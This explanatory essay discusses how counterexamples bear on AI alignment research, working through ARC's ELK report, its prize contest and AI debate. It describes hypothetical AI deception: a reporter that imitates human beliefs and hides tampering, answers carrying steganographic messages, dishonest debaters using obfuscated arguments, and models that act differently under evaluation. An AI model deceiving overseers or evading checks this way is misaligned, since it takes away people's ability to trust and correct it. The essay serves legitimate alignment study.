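# How far counterexamples to alignment proposals count against a research direction

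## Schemes, families of schemes and research directions

AI alignment researchers try to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and in particular to keep a capable system from deceiving the people who run it or resisting their corrections. They propose ways to train, question or supervise a system so that it behaves well even when its work is too complicated for people to check. Critics often reply with counterexamples, which describe situations where a proposal would give a bad result. A good counterexample can refute a proposal in a paragraph, but it is harder to judge how much it counts against the wider line of work behind the proposal. That judgment matters to anyone deciding which research to fund, join or give up.

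Much of this argument is theoretical because the systems that worry researchers most do not exist yet. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, fear that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability may fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to find a replacement. Researchers can test more today than they could in 2021. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten alignment failures, and the best training methods the agents found reduced those failures significantly. Public benchmarks already measure many such failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). But benchmarks can only measure models that already exist. Some models can also tell an evaluation from real use and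 behave differently in the two, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release on a large scientific review of AI risk. A good test score therefore does not settle what a stronger model would do.

### What a critic can claim

A *scheme* is one proposal, specific enough that a critic can say what it would do in a given case. Christiano describes a simple one in *My research methodology*. An AI predicts what its cameras will show if it carries out a plan, people rate the predicted videos, and the AI picks plans whose videos people would rate highly.

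A *counterexample* is a described case in which a scheme gives a bad result. Christiano's counterexample to the video scheme is an imagined plan that hacks the cameras to show something pleasant but false. The raters like the video, so the AI picks the plan.

A *repair* is a change to a scheme that removes a counterexample while keeping the core idea. For example, the designers might give the raters AI assistants that point out what they missed, or have two AIs argue about the plan in front of the raters, roughly as in AI debate.

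A *family* is the set of schemes that share a stated property, such as "people judge each plan only by its predicted video". Doubling the number of raters keeps a scheme in that family, and the camera-hacking plan still defeats it. Letting the raters hear arguments takes the scheme out of the family, so the critic has to look for a counterexample again.

A *research direction* is an aim and a core idea that people pursue through successive schemes. Here the aim is to supervise plans that people cannot follow, and the core idea is to train on human judgment. A direction is not tied to a fixed set of schemes, so its supporters can switch from one family of schemes to another and still be pursuing the same direction.

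Someone who holds up a counterexample may have any of these claims in mind:

- This scheme fails in some case.
- Every scheme in this family fails in some case.
- This direction will produce nothing useful.

One counterexample is enough to show that a scheme fails. Similar schemes have to be checked separately, against the same case and others. Even a proof that every scheme in a family fails leaves supporters of the direction free to try schemes outside that family. It also leaves open whether a scheme that fails in some cases is still worth having. The claim that a direction will produce nothing useful is a prediction about what people will think of later, and it does not follow logically from any number of failed schemes.

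### Three points, two lines and a curve

Suppose the task is to find a formula whose graph passes through the points (0,0), (1,1) and (2,4). Someone proposes the line y = x, which passes through the first two points but gives 2 instead of 4 at x = 2. They then try y = 2x, which gives 4 at x = 2 but gives 2 instead of 1 at x = 1. Each failure refutes only one line, so infinitely many lines remain after any finite number of failures.

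Refuting all lines takes an argument about a property they share. A line has the same slope everywhere. Between (0,0) and (1,1) the slope is (1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = 1, and between (1,1) and (2,4) it is (4 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 3. No line has both slopes, so no line fits all three points, including lines nobody has written down.

Every line misses at least one of the three points, but no single point rules out every line, and some line passes through any two of them. Similarly, a critic of a family of schemes should not count on finding one counterexample that defeats every member, and a builder who has a separate answer to each known counterexample has not yet shown that one scheme can handle them all.

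The curve y = x² fits the points, giving 0, 1 and 4 at x = 0, 1 and 2. The direction "find a polynomial" (a formula built from whole-number powers of x, lines included) thus survives the refutation of lines by giving up the constant slope on which that refutation depended. Supporters of lines can instead relax the task to allow an approximate fit, since y = 2x − ½ comes within ½ of every point.

The search in this example was bound to succeed, because any finite set of points with different x-values lies on the graph of some polynomial. Research usually has no such guarantee, and no comparable theorem shows that an alignment direction contains a good scheme.

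### Why one refutation is cheap and a general one is dear

Optimization, the mathematics of finding best solutions, offers a similar real case. A linear program is the problem of finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints. The permitted solutions form a polyhedron, a flat-sided solid with as many dimensions as the problem has variables. The simplex method moves along the edges of this solid from corner to corner, improving the solution as it goes, and a "pivot rule" determines the next edge. Each pivot rule is a scheme. For decades researchers asked whether any rule keeps the number of steps polynomial, meaning below some fixed power of the problem's size.

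Researchers found hard examples for pivot rules one rule at a time. Bárász and Vempala, in *A New Approach to Strongly Polynomial Linear Programming*, list the Klee–Minty cube of 1972 among the known difficult examples. It is a slightly squashed cube on which the original pivot rule visits every corner, and the number of corners doubles with each added dimension. Half a century later, Disser, Loho and colleagues, in *Lower Bounds for Ranking-Based Pivot Rules*, still described almost all the negative results as tailored to single rules "with little hope of generalization". They instead sorted rules by the information they use, and studied those that look only at how the available moves rank by index number, by rate of improvement and by total improvement. They proved that any such rule that uses no randomness and no memory of earlier steps takes more than polynomially many steps on some problems,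 however it combines the rankings. The result covers a great many rules nobody had proposed, but not randomized ones.

In November 2026, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a path of polynomial length along the edges connects any two corners of a polyhedron. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration in 2010 that tried to prove or disprove it. The disproof refutes every edge-walking rule, because some pairs of corners on the new polyhedra have no short path between them, and a method that must walk from one to the other will be slow whatever rule it follows.

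Research on the simplex method nevertheless continues, because it had already moved beyond the family of methods that the result rules out. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, accepts that the result ends all hope of a polynomial-time simplex method of the traditional kind, which visits only exact corners. She also judges the result to have limited practical relevance. The smallest polyhedron in the construction has 10 to the power 10¹⁹ dimensions, according to an AI estimate she cites. Working software also does not keep to exact corners, because it shifts the constraints slightly, a trick called perturbation. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), which Huiberts co-wrote, had already proved that a simplex method with such shifts needs only a few steps, with a bound that depends mainly on how well scaled the problem is.

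Refuting a family of schemes is harder than refuting a single scheme because the argument has to cover more. A builder proposes schemes and a breaker looks for counterexamples, and the breaker needs only one case to refute a scheme. Christiano remarks that it is often easier to think of a single story about how an algorithm fails than to characterize how it behaves in practice. The story must hold together when someone asks for more detail, but it need not be likely, and nobody has to run anything. To refute a family, the critic must cover schemes that nobody has written down, which first requires defining exactly what counts as a scheme.

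Lynch (1989), in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, shows how much work that account can take. Her field studies programs that run separately and have to cooperate. An early problem was how to let programs take turns with a single resource by reading and writing a shared variable. Researchers had published a series of algorithms for it without any formal model. Then Armin Cremers and Tom Hibbard set out to prove the very modest result that two programs need a variable with at least three possible values to take turns fairly, and that three are enough. Before they could prove it, they had to define the full set of permissible programs and what "fair" and "making progress" meant.

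Lynch reports that her guesses about which way a result would go were wrong about half the time. She and her colleagues were once trying to prove that *n* programs need about *n* values to share the resource without any of them being locked out forever. They learned from their failed proofs what features a working algorithm would need, and found one that used around *n*/2. Lynch also thinks impossibility proofs are much easier in her field than in most others, because each program's limited view of the rest of the system constrains it so strongly. Alignment researchers rarely have a model that exact, so when one of them says "nothing of this kind can work" without offering a proof, a reader should treat the claim as a hunch, though perhaps a well-informed one.

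### Worst-case and expected-case standards

Whether a counterexample rules out even a single scheme depends on the standard the scheme has to meet. Under the *worst-case standard*, which Christiano and colleagues use, researchers reject a scheme if it fails in any possible case, however unlikely. The weaker *expected-case standard* requires only that the scheme work in the cases people expect to meet, perhaps with some tolerated rate of failure.

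For example, the line y = x is right at x = 0 and x = 1 but wrong at x = 2. If users ask for the value at x = 2 once in a thousand times, and otherwise at 0 or 1, the line is right 99.9% of the time. The counterexample at x = 2 makes it fail the worst-case standard, but it still passes an expected-case standard set at 99%.

A worst-case counterexample only has to be possible, not likely. Christiano says he does not know if or when the camera-hacking story would happen. He thinks it is pretty likely eventually but far from certain, and he rejects the scheme anyway because he can find no contradiction between the story and what he knows about the world. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski notes that people new to the literature may think researchers confidently expect "wireheading", in which an AI trained on rewards takes control of the reward signal. According to Demski, the point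 is that reward signals cannot rule it out.

Shlegeris, in *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, thinks people run together several different reasons for holding a proposal to such a harsh rule. Suppose ten clever people inspect the actions proposed by a hostile AI. The AI will search for a harmful action they overlook, so it hardly matters that such actions are rare. The usual training process, by contrast, is not aimed at producing a hostile model. If a few hostile models could slip through it, Shlegeris argues, what matters is how common they are, not whether any exist. Showing that a failure is possible is therefore a strong objection to relying on the inspectors, but a much weaker one to relying on the training process.

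A researcher may also adopt a pessimistic assumption for convenience. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message. This is usually false, but a method that is secure under this assumption will also work in easier conditions. Christiano similarly considers simple, extreme cases because they are quick to reason about. He put the chance of finding a strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50% and acknowledged that the task might be impossible.

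One commenter on Demski's essay complains that the rule pushes researchers to drop simple approaches over speculative dangers, until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". The commenter would rather respond to the wireheading objection by finding out which training conditions make it true. Demski replies that a builder can make that very argument, and that researchers can return to an approach they had set aside. This is a fair description of the method, but it depends on researchers actually returning to those approaches.

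Optimization gives some support to both sides. Wright (2025), in *Optimization in Theory and Practice*, notes that algorithms often run far faster than their worst-case bounds suggest, sometimes because the bad instances are rare. But the search for a linear programming method with a polynomial worst-case bound eventually led to interior-point methods, which became important in practice for large problems.

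One plan can also use both standards. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes the Alignment Research Center's more recent proposal to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. An unlikely failure no longer disqualifies the model by itself. But the estimator has to be "adversarially robust", so a breaker who finds a model that makes it estimate wrongly has found a counterexample in the old, strict sense.

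## Stating what a counterexample refutes

Judging a counterexample starts with writing down exactly what it refutes and what else had to be true for it to work. A 2021 report by Christiano and colleagues is good material for practicing this. They propose nine schemes for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which means getting a model to report what it knows, including facts that nobody can see from its ordinary output. For each scheme, they describe a case that defeats, or at least threatens, it.

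### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, that protects a diamond. It has so many sensors and moving parts that no person could operate it, so an AI does. One part of the AI, the *predictor*, receives the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera would show next. The AI then chooses the actions whose predicted footage people would like most, as in Christiano's video scheme.

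A plan could also hack the camera by letting a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens, so that the footage would look fine. But to predict that footage, the predictor must have computed that the picture would be there. If the developers could ask it "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get a truthful answer, they could reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

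The developers therefore attach a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions. They hope to get a *direct translator*, which translates the predictor's model of the world into human terms and answers from that. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, a direct translator searches those points for the diamond and reports where it is. They may instead get a *human simulator*, which works out what a person watching the footage would believe and answers with that. With the picture in front of the lens, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

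### One round of the game

The builder first proposes the simplest scheme, which the report calls the baseline. A weak AI operates the vault, so people can follow everything that happens, including a few clumsy attempts at tampering. People answer questions about these scenes, and the developers train the reporter to give the same answers. They hope it will still answer honestly when a stronger AI does things people cannot follow.

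The breaker replies with a test case, which has to specify how the predictor works and how people think. In the report's test case, the predictor and people use different Bayes nets. A Bayes net is a network of variables, such as "the diamond is in the room" or "this wire carries a current", with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The builder then names the direct translator as the reporter that training ought to produce in this case. The breaker answers that training could equally produce the human simulator.

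Suppose people label 1,000 easy scenes and get them all right. The direct translator and the human simulator both match every label, because in these scenes what people believe is also what happened, so the labels don't favor either one. Then the strong AI takes over and produces ten scenes with invisible tampering. The direct translator reports the tampering in all ten, while the human simulator never reports it. If people had mislabeled a few of the easy scenes, the human simulator would have scored better than the direct translator, since it copies their mistakes.

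The builder can still respond by asking for more detail and looking for a contradiction in the breaker's story. If the builder finds one, the breaker needs a new case; otherwise, the builder needs a new scheme.

Christiano and colleagues do not count every wrong answer as a win for the breaker. The breaker has to argue three things:

- The model understands the question. It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
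- The answer is unambiguously wrong. The question should concern something concrete, such as whether a diamond is in a room, and the situation should not be a borderline one.
- The model knows better. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

The stolen diamond example meets all three conditions. A model that had never worked out where the diamond went would fail the third, and its wrong answer would come from ignorance. The conditions also let the researchers work without an exact definition of knowledge. In a comment on *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's post announcing the work, a team member writes that the loose definitions are good enough as long as schemes fail in clear cases. If only borderline cases remained, firmer definitions would start to matter.

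### Three attempts at better labels

The human simulator does well in the baseline because every label is a viewer's opinion. So in the builder's next scheme, the labels come from a trusted person who knows more than the viewers. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then writes down what really happened.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with a camera with a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. A viewer happens to think of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates the viewer now gives the wrong answer during training and loses points for it, so the original counterexample no longer works.

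The breaker therefore describes a better imitator that uses human concepts as thoroughly as it can. It checks for all hundred weaknesses, finds the ninth, and matches the operator's label. It fails later, when the strong AI corrupts the camera's memory through a fact about transistors that no person knows.

If the trouble is that people know too little, AI assistants could teach them more. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep such assistants honest, including AI debate, and the report assumes that one of them works. It objects that the teaching may cost too much. Developers train the predictor by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. Knowledge that gradient descent picks up at little cost may be very expensive to turn into something a person can understand. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes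 of proteins, might cost much less to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. Christiano and colleagues want a solution that costs only slightly more than training the AI without safeguards. People may never learn everything the predictor knows on that budget. If they don't, a reporter that imitates the best-informed people the budget allows will fit every label and still miss some tampering.

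The last of these schemes, imitative generalization, is meant to avoid the effort that science takes. A search procedure looks for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict best. People adopt that change and use it to label scenes. But the picture that predicts best might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could use it to label only the footage itself. The report compares this to receiving the program code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. The code would predict everything, but someone would still have to find the diamond in it.

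Christiano and colleagues think they can still make progress. People who could watch the code run might recognize the right correspondence, perhaps within a few years, even if discovering the code themselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. But the researchers lack a description of how people would recognize it that covers any code they might receive.

### How far each counterexample reaches

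The four cases defeat different sets of schemes.

| Scheme | Case that defeats it | Other schemes the same case defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | A reporter imitates an ordinary viewer | Variants with more easy scenes or more careful viewers |
| Human operator | A reporter makes the best possible use of human concepts | The baseline, and any scheme that takes its labels from what people already understand |
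| AI-assisted science | A reporter imitates the best-informed people the budget allows | Both schemes above, and any that takes its labels from what people can learn within the budget |
| Imitative generalization | The best predictive picture lacks the concepts people need for labeling | Other schemes in which people adopt a picture chosen only for its predictions |

No single case here covers every scheme that relies only on better training data, but the pattern behind the first three comes close. A reporter that perfectly imitates the labeling process P, whether people or machines carry it out, makes no errors on P's labels. An honest reporter makes one error for each label that P gets wrong. The imitator therefore never does worse than the honest reporter, and adding more labels from P cannot change that, so training on answers alone does not favor honesty.

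This argument assumes that the reporter can imitate P without too much computation. The operator scheme challenged that assumption, because a reporter cannot see what the operator was thinking. The breaker therefore had to find a substitute that fitted the labels in another way. A builder who finds labels that take too much computation to imitate has an answer to the pattern.

After the report, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest whose rules, *Prizes for ELK proposals*, state the general claim only as a suspicion that better data cannot solve ELK. The researchers think they are most likely to be surprised by a way to make gaming the training signal computationally hard, perhaps with the AI's own help. So each counterexample refutes a particular scheme and its close relatives, while the claim that no data-only scheme can work has an argument behind it but no proof.

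At the start of a round, the builder often has only a rough idea, such as "label only the scenes we are sure about", that could lead to many schemes. The breaker tries to defeat all of them at once. If that proves hard, the builder has to fill in details, which makes the breaker's job easier. A counterexample to the rough idea would rule out more than a counterexample to the detailed version, so a reader should check which of the two the critic gave. Christiano and colleagues leave much of this informal because they expect to be able to make any step precise if asked. If they couldn't do that for a vague counterexample, they would take it as a sign that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

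### Looking inside the reporter

If the builder cannot tell the two reporters apart by their answers, another option is to look at how the reporters compute them. Each of the remaining five schemes penalizes a feature that the human simulator should have and the direct translator should lack.

One scheme penalizes complexity, because a human simulator has to contain a model of human thinking, whereas a direct translator needs only a sort of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours. The breaker replies that the dictionary grows with the predictor while the model of human thinking stays the same size, so with a large enough predictor, the human simulator is simpler.

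Penalizing computation time faces a similar but weaker counterexample. The direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, while the human simulator has to reason through the human picture from scratch. The counterexample works only if that reasoning is easy in all the training scenes. Christiano and colleagues say this case offers much more hope than the earlier ones, because they cannot rule out a clever set of scenes that makes the human simulator too slow.

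The builder can also penalize a reporter for relying on the late stages of the predictor's computation. The human simulator needs the finished footage, which comes last, while the direct translator needs only the diamond's location. The breaker responds with a robber who tampers with the camera first and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it will be is still uncertain. The human simulator can therefore answer at that point, earlier than the direct translator.

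Another penalty relies on a human simulator working with any predictor that produces footage, whereas a direct translator works only with its own. A reporter can avoid the penalty by memorizing what its predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. This is easy if the predictor has a short description, as a simulation built on a few physical laws would.

In the final scheme, people compare a reporter's answers across many scenes. They might notice that it reports tampering in one scene but not in a nearly identical one where the tampering is harder to see. The breaker argues that a reporter could also learn to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues say this argument is far from conclusive, and they think some consistency check might give honesty a large advantage.

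Citing the report as nine refutations therefore oversimplifies it. The baseline has a clear counterexample, but the consistency scheme has only a worry that nobody has fully worked out. The researchers saw little reason to think they faced an insurmountable obstacle. At first, they believed the main difficulty was finding any training signal that favors the direct translator. By the end, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of that difficulty, and they were no longer sure that a fundamental difficulty existed. Christiano put the chance that ELK has a worst-case solution at perhaps 50%.

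### What the prize entries ran into

In early 2022 the center invited anyone to play builder, for prizes of $5,000 to $50,000. An entry could win without solving ELK, as long as it handled every counterexample on a published list, so that the breaker would need to assume something new about the world to defeat it.

The Alignment Research Center received 197 proposals and gave 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. That total includes $70,000 awarded in an early round to eight people for entries chosen from 30 proposals, according to the center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. Nobody won the top prize of $50,000, which the rules reserved for ideas that were new to the center and especially promising or hard to break. Most submissions explored approaches the center's researchers had already considered.

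The center grouped about 90% of the entries by the counterexample that applied to them. A popular idea was to train a reporter whose answers help another AI. In *ELK contest submission route understanding through the human*, an entry by Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma and Ramana Kumar, the model has to rely on the reporter's answers to make its predictions. A human simulator passes on less of what the model knows, so the predictions should be less accurate and training should favor the direct translator.

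The breaker's easy reply is that the reporter could use steganography, hiding what it knows in the wording of innocent-looking answers. Entries that this defeated received at most an honorable mention. Better entries restricted the wording or checked that answers agreed with one another. To defeat those, the breaker had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in answers people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center regarded this as a substantial extra assumption and awarded prizes to schemes that the breaker could defeat only by making it.

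Many of the center's replies assume that simulating a human is much simpler and faster than translating honestly. Under this assumption, rewarding reporters whose answers vary more fails, because a reporter can pick at random among the stories a human would find believable. Detecting human simulators by their resemblance to models that predict human behavior also fails, because a scrambled human simulator would still be simpler and faster than an honest translator. The replies to proposals to train on increasingly careful judges, hide parts of the input, or train a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors rely on the same assumption. The center also reused the story of the robber who fixes the camera first, almost unchanged, against entries that limited how much of the predictor a reporter could read. Showing that honest translation is usually simpler and faster than simulating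 a human would weaken many of these counterexamples at once.

### Why "unrealistic" is no defense

Under the worst-case standard, a counterexample whose predictor thinks in Bayes nets counts against the builder's proposal even if no real AI or person thinks that way, because such a predictor is neither logically inconsistent nor physically impossible. Christiano and colleagues agree that a real predictor will be messier.

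They also give a reason that does not depend on the standard. It would be strange for a scheme to work for messy, realistic predictors but fail for a tidy one, since nothing about a Bayes net forces a reporter to lie. Failure in the tidy case is therefore some evidence that the scheme would also fail in messy ones. This is plausible, but it is a judgment about how AI systems will turn out, and someone who expects real models to share most of our concepts could reasonably reject it.

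Some counterexamples are much stranger than a picture in front of a lens. One proposal was to have a model predict the readings of many extra sensors, including ones nobody had installed, and show people those predictions so that they could spot tampering. One counterexample to this in the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* is a swarm of tiny machines that has replaced everything in the room with fakes. If someone breaks an egg to see whether it is real, the machines produce the sound of the shell and then the yolk. The post claims only that such failures are possible. It does not estimate how likely they are, and it puts the burden of proof on the builder.

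The verdict on the baseline therefore doesn't settle whether the baseline is useful in practice. Both reporters fit the training data, and Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one gradient descent would find. Many people who are optimistic about alignment expect, in effect, that it will find the honest one. The counterexample is a reason to check that expectation, but it doesn't show how often the expectation will be wrong.

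### A failed case condemns a bundle

Philosophers of science call this difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem. The physicist Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment* that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To derive a prediction, a physicist also relies on theories about the instruments, the surroundings and much else. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of those theories is wrong, but the experiment does not show which.

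Duhem's example is Newton's theory that light consists of fast particles. Together with Newton's other assumptions, it implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault measured the speeds and found the opposite. Duhem agreed that this refuted Newton's system as a whole, but not that it refuted the idea of light particles, because the mistake might lie in Newton's assumptions about the forces acting on them in water. In the terms used here, Foucault had refuted a scheme whose core idea could still have been used in another scheme.

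Blaming a background assumption is sometimes right. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers blamed the assumption that there were only seven planets, and so found Neptune. They tried to explain Mercury's stray orbit the same way, by supposing an inner planet, Vulcan, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* recounts. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein later explained the orbit. Willard Van Orman Quine extended Duhem's point from physics to all knowledge. He argued that a person can keep any belief by changing enough others, though many such changes would be ridiculous.

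The counterexample to AI-assisted science rests on a bundle of this kind:

1. The developers train the reporter only on labels from people and their assistants.
2. The predictor knows something that those people cannot learn within the budget.
3. Imitating those people is no harder for the reporter than translating honestly.
4. Training settles on the imitator.
5. The scheme may cost only slightly more than ordinary training.
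6. The scheme has to work in every possible case.

A builder can reject any of them. Builders who add penalties on the reporter's inner workings reject the first. A government that could make every developer pay more for safety might reject the fifth. The second, third and fourth concern how AI systems turn out, and experiments can provide evidence for or against them.

One large difference from physics is that Foucault's light really did travel more slowly in water, whereas the breaker's vault is imaginary and gives no evidence that assumptions two to four are true. Adopting the worst-case standard means agreeing in advance that the scheme fails if those assumptions could all be true together. Without that standard, the argument also depends on how likely the assumptions are.

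### Playing for probabilities

Demski's *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* shows how to play the same game when the likelihood of a counterexample matters. The breaker still looks for counterexamples, but a builder who thinks one is improbable has to state an assumption that makes it so. The breaker then asks whether the counterexample is plausible enough to make that assumption too doubtful for the builder to rely on. The breaker can also look for gaps in the reasoning from the assumptions to the conclusion.

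Suppose, for illustration, that both sides agree the predictor has a 50% chance of knowing something people cannot learn in time. If it does, imitation has a 40% chance of being the easier option, and if it is, training has a 50% chance of settling on it. The probability of this failure is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. A builder who needs the risk below 1% still has to repair the scheme, and can try to lower any of the three probabilities.

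Demski also suggests counting how many assumptions a safety case can lose before it fails. For example, a plan might have three separate arguments for safety, one using assumptions A and B, another using B and C, and the third using A and C. If the breaker refutes A, the argument from B and C still holds, so this plan has a safety margin of one. A plan with a single argument has a margin of zero. Demski warns that people can inflate the number by counting weak arguments.

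He thinks of the builder and breaker as partners who guard against different errors. A good breaker looks for a counterexample that rules out as many similar proposals as possible. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical objection, that is encouraging, because it suggests the basic plan survived.

The commenter who complained about contorted solutions has another objection, about timing. If researchers had to choose a scheme tomorrow, they would have to add up their current probabilities, but when they are deciding whether an approach is promising, they can often gather more evidence first. The commenter's example is an AI that developers reward for approaching diamonds, which might learn to want either diamonds or the reward signal itself. The commenter conjectures that the AI will start out with a concept of diamonds but no detailed picture of its own training, so early rewards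 will teach it to want diamonds. Experiments on present-day models could test parts of that conjecture.

Demski accepts that a builder may respond to a counterexample by running an experiment, but he doubts that the results would carry over to much more capable systems. He suspects that a large enough network contains the unwanted solution from the start, so training has to push actively against it. He says a measure of simplicity that reliably favors the wanted solution would change his mind. The commenter concedes that the complaint is more about how people tend to play the game than about its rules. They still disagree about how far evidence from today's models applies to much more capable ones, which further counterexamples will not settle.

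### Writing the claim down

Before arguing about a counterexample, it helps to answer six questions on paper. Here they are with answers for the baseline.

1. *Which scheme fails?* Training a reporter on questions that people can answer confidently, with no penalty on how it computes its answers.
2. *In what case?* A stronger AI tampers with the camera in a way that viewers cannot detect but the predictor foresees.
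3. *What goes wrong, and is it clearly wrong?* The reporter answers that the diamond is in the room. The diamond is gone, and the predictor's own calculations include the theft.
4. *What else has to be true?* The strong AI can tamper in ways that people do not understand, and training has settled on the human simulator.
5. *Which standard does the scheme fail?* The worst-case standard. A verdict under an expected-case standard would need an estimate of how often training produces a human simulator.
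6. *Which other schemes does the same case defeat?* Those that take all their labels from viewers' judgments. The operator scheme needs a new counterexample.

The refuted claim then fits in one sentence: "Training on easy questions guarantees an honest reporter, whatever the predictor is like inside."

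## Repairing a broken scheme, with AI debate as the example

After a counterexample, a builder usually tries to change the scheme just enough that the counterexample no longer works. The new scheme will have drawbacks, such as needing more resources, depending on extra assumptions or working for fewer questions, and anyone judging the repair needs to know which apply. AI debate is a useful example because researchers have broken and repaired it repeatedly since 2018, and often the same people did both.

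### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training two AIs to argue in front of a human judge. Both AIs see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. The judge then picks a winner, and training rewards each AI only for winning.

Suppose two AIs, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to hear every consideration, because each debater has a reason to raise whatever hurts the other's case most. The scheme depends on the claim that, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

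Irving and colleagues supported the idea with a theorem about PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with only polynomial time can settle any problem in PSPACE. Without an opponent to point out flaws, the same judge could settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to check.

Counting primes shows how this works. There are 78,498 prime numbers below 1,000,000. Suppose Alice says there are 78,499. She also has to say how many lie below 500,000. If she gives the correct number, 41,538, she is committed to 36,961 in the upper half, which is one too many. Bob points to the upper half, Alice has to split it again, and after about 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract, and test whether that one number is prime.

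Bob can play this way only if he knows the correct count for every range. The theorem assumes the debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues offered it as an analogy and did not expect real AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

"AI Safety via Debate" also reports a small experiment in which an image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% of the time if it didn't. Debate without this rule therefore improved on random pixels by 15 percentage points, and the rule added another 14.5.

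### Failures that better rules could fix

Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, tried the game with people in both roles. The debaters argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. Their *Debate update* (2020) lists the ways a dishonest debater could win and the rule they added against each.

| What the dishonest debater does | Repair |
|---|---|
| Evades questions and steers away from weak points | *Structured debate*: each side states a set of claims, the other side objects, and the next round is about one disputed claim |
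| Makes true claims that mislead when taken together | *Meta-debate*: the debaters may argue about which answer the claims support |
| Speaks vaguely and chooses a convenient meaning later | *Cross-examination*: the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement |
| Keeps returning to the same question | *Recursion payments*: a debater gives up a little of its score to choose the next claim |
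| Exaggerates probabilities | *Scoring rules*: the score depends on how accurate the stated probabilities are |
| Exploits doubt about which of two linked claims is false | *Conditioning*: answers to later questions take the opponent's earlier answers as given |

Cross-examination works because the saved copy has no access to the later debate, so it cannot adjust its meaning to fit. Nobody can save a copy of a human debater, so the researchers proposed bringing in a teammate who had seen only the earlier part. Cross-examination also strengthened the theory by extending what debate between unlimited debaters can settle from PSPACE to all of NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions take exponential time to check.

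Without a scoring rule, a debater rewarded for winning learns to exaggerate. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and an honest debater says 98% while a dishonest one says 99.99%. In 98 cases out of 100, the claim turns out true and the dishonest number looks better. Under a logarithmic scoring rule, a debater loses −ln p points, where p is the probability they gave to the actual outcome. The honest debater then loses 0.098 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.184, because exaggerating loses many more points in the rare cases where the claim is false.

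Each of these repairs removed the advantage of a particular trick without excluding any questions, so the researchers could still hope that debate would answer every question it could answer in the original theorem.

### Obfuscated arguments

One tactic, the *obfuscated argument*, still worked under all the new rules. It is a long argument that both debaters know contains an error, although neither can find it efficiently.

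Barnes and Christiano illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller primes, but finding those primes is extremely hard. Suppose the debate is about whether it has any smaller prime factors. The honest debater says that it does, and offers a proof that one of the quick tests is reliable:

1. A certain lemma is true.
2. The lemma implies that the test never wrongly reports a prime as composite.

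The dishonest debater says that it has none. It picks a number X such that a factor seems about as likely to lie below X as above it, and offers an argument of the same shape:

1. There is no prime factor below X.
2. There is no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but cannot say which, because a debater who could reliably tell could factor the number. The dishonest debater can keep splitting, and after 20 rounds there are about a million claims, of which only one or two are false. A judge who checks a few of them will almost certainly find them correct, just as with the honest proof. The dishonest debater can also copy the honest one's complaint and say that the proof about the test must contain a mistake somewhere.

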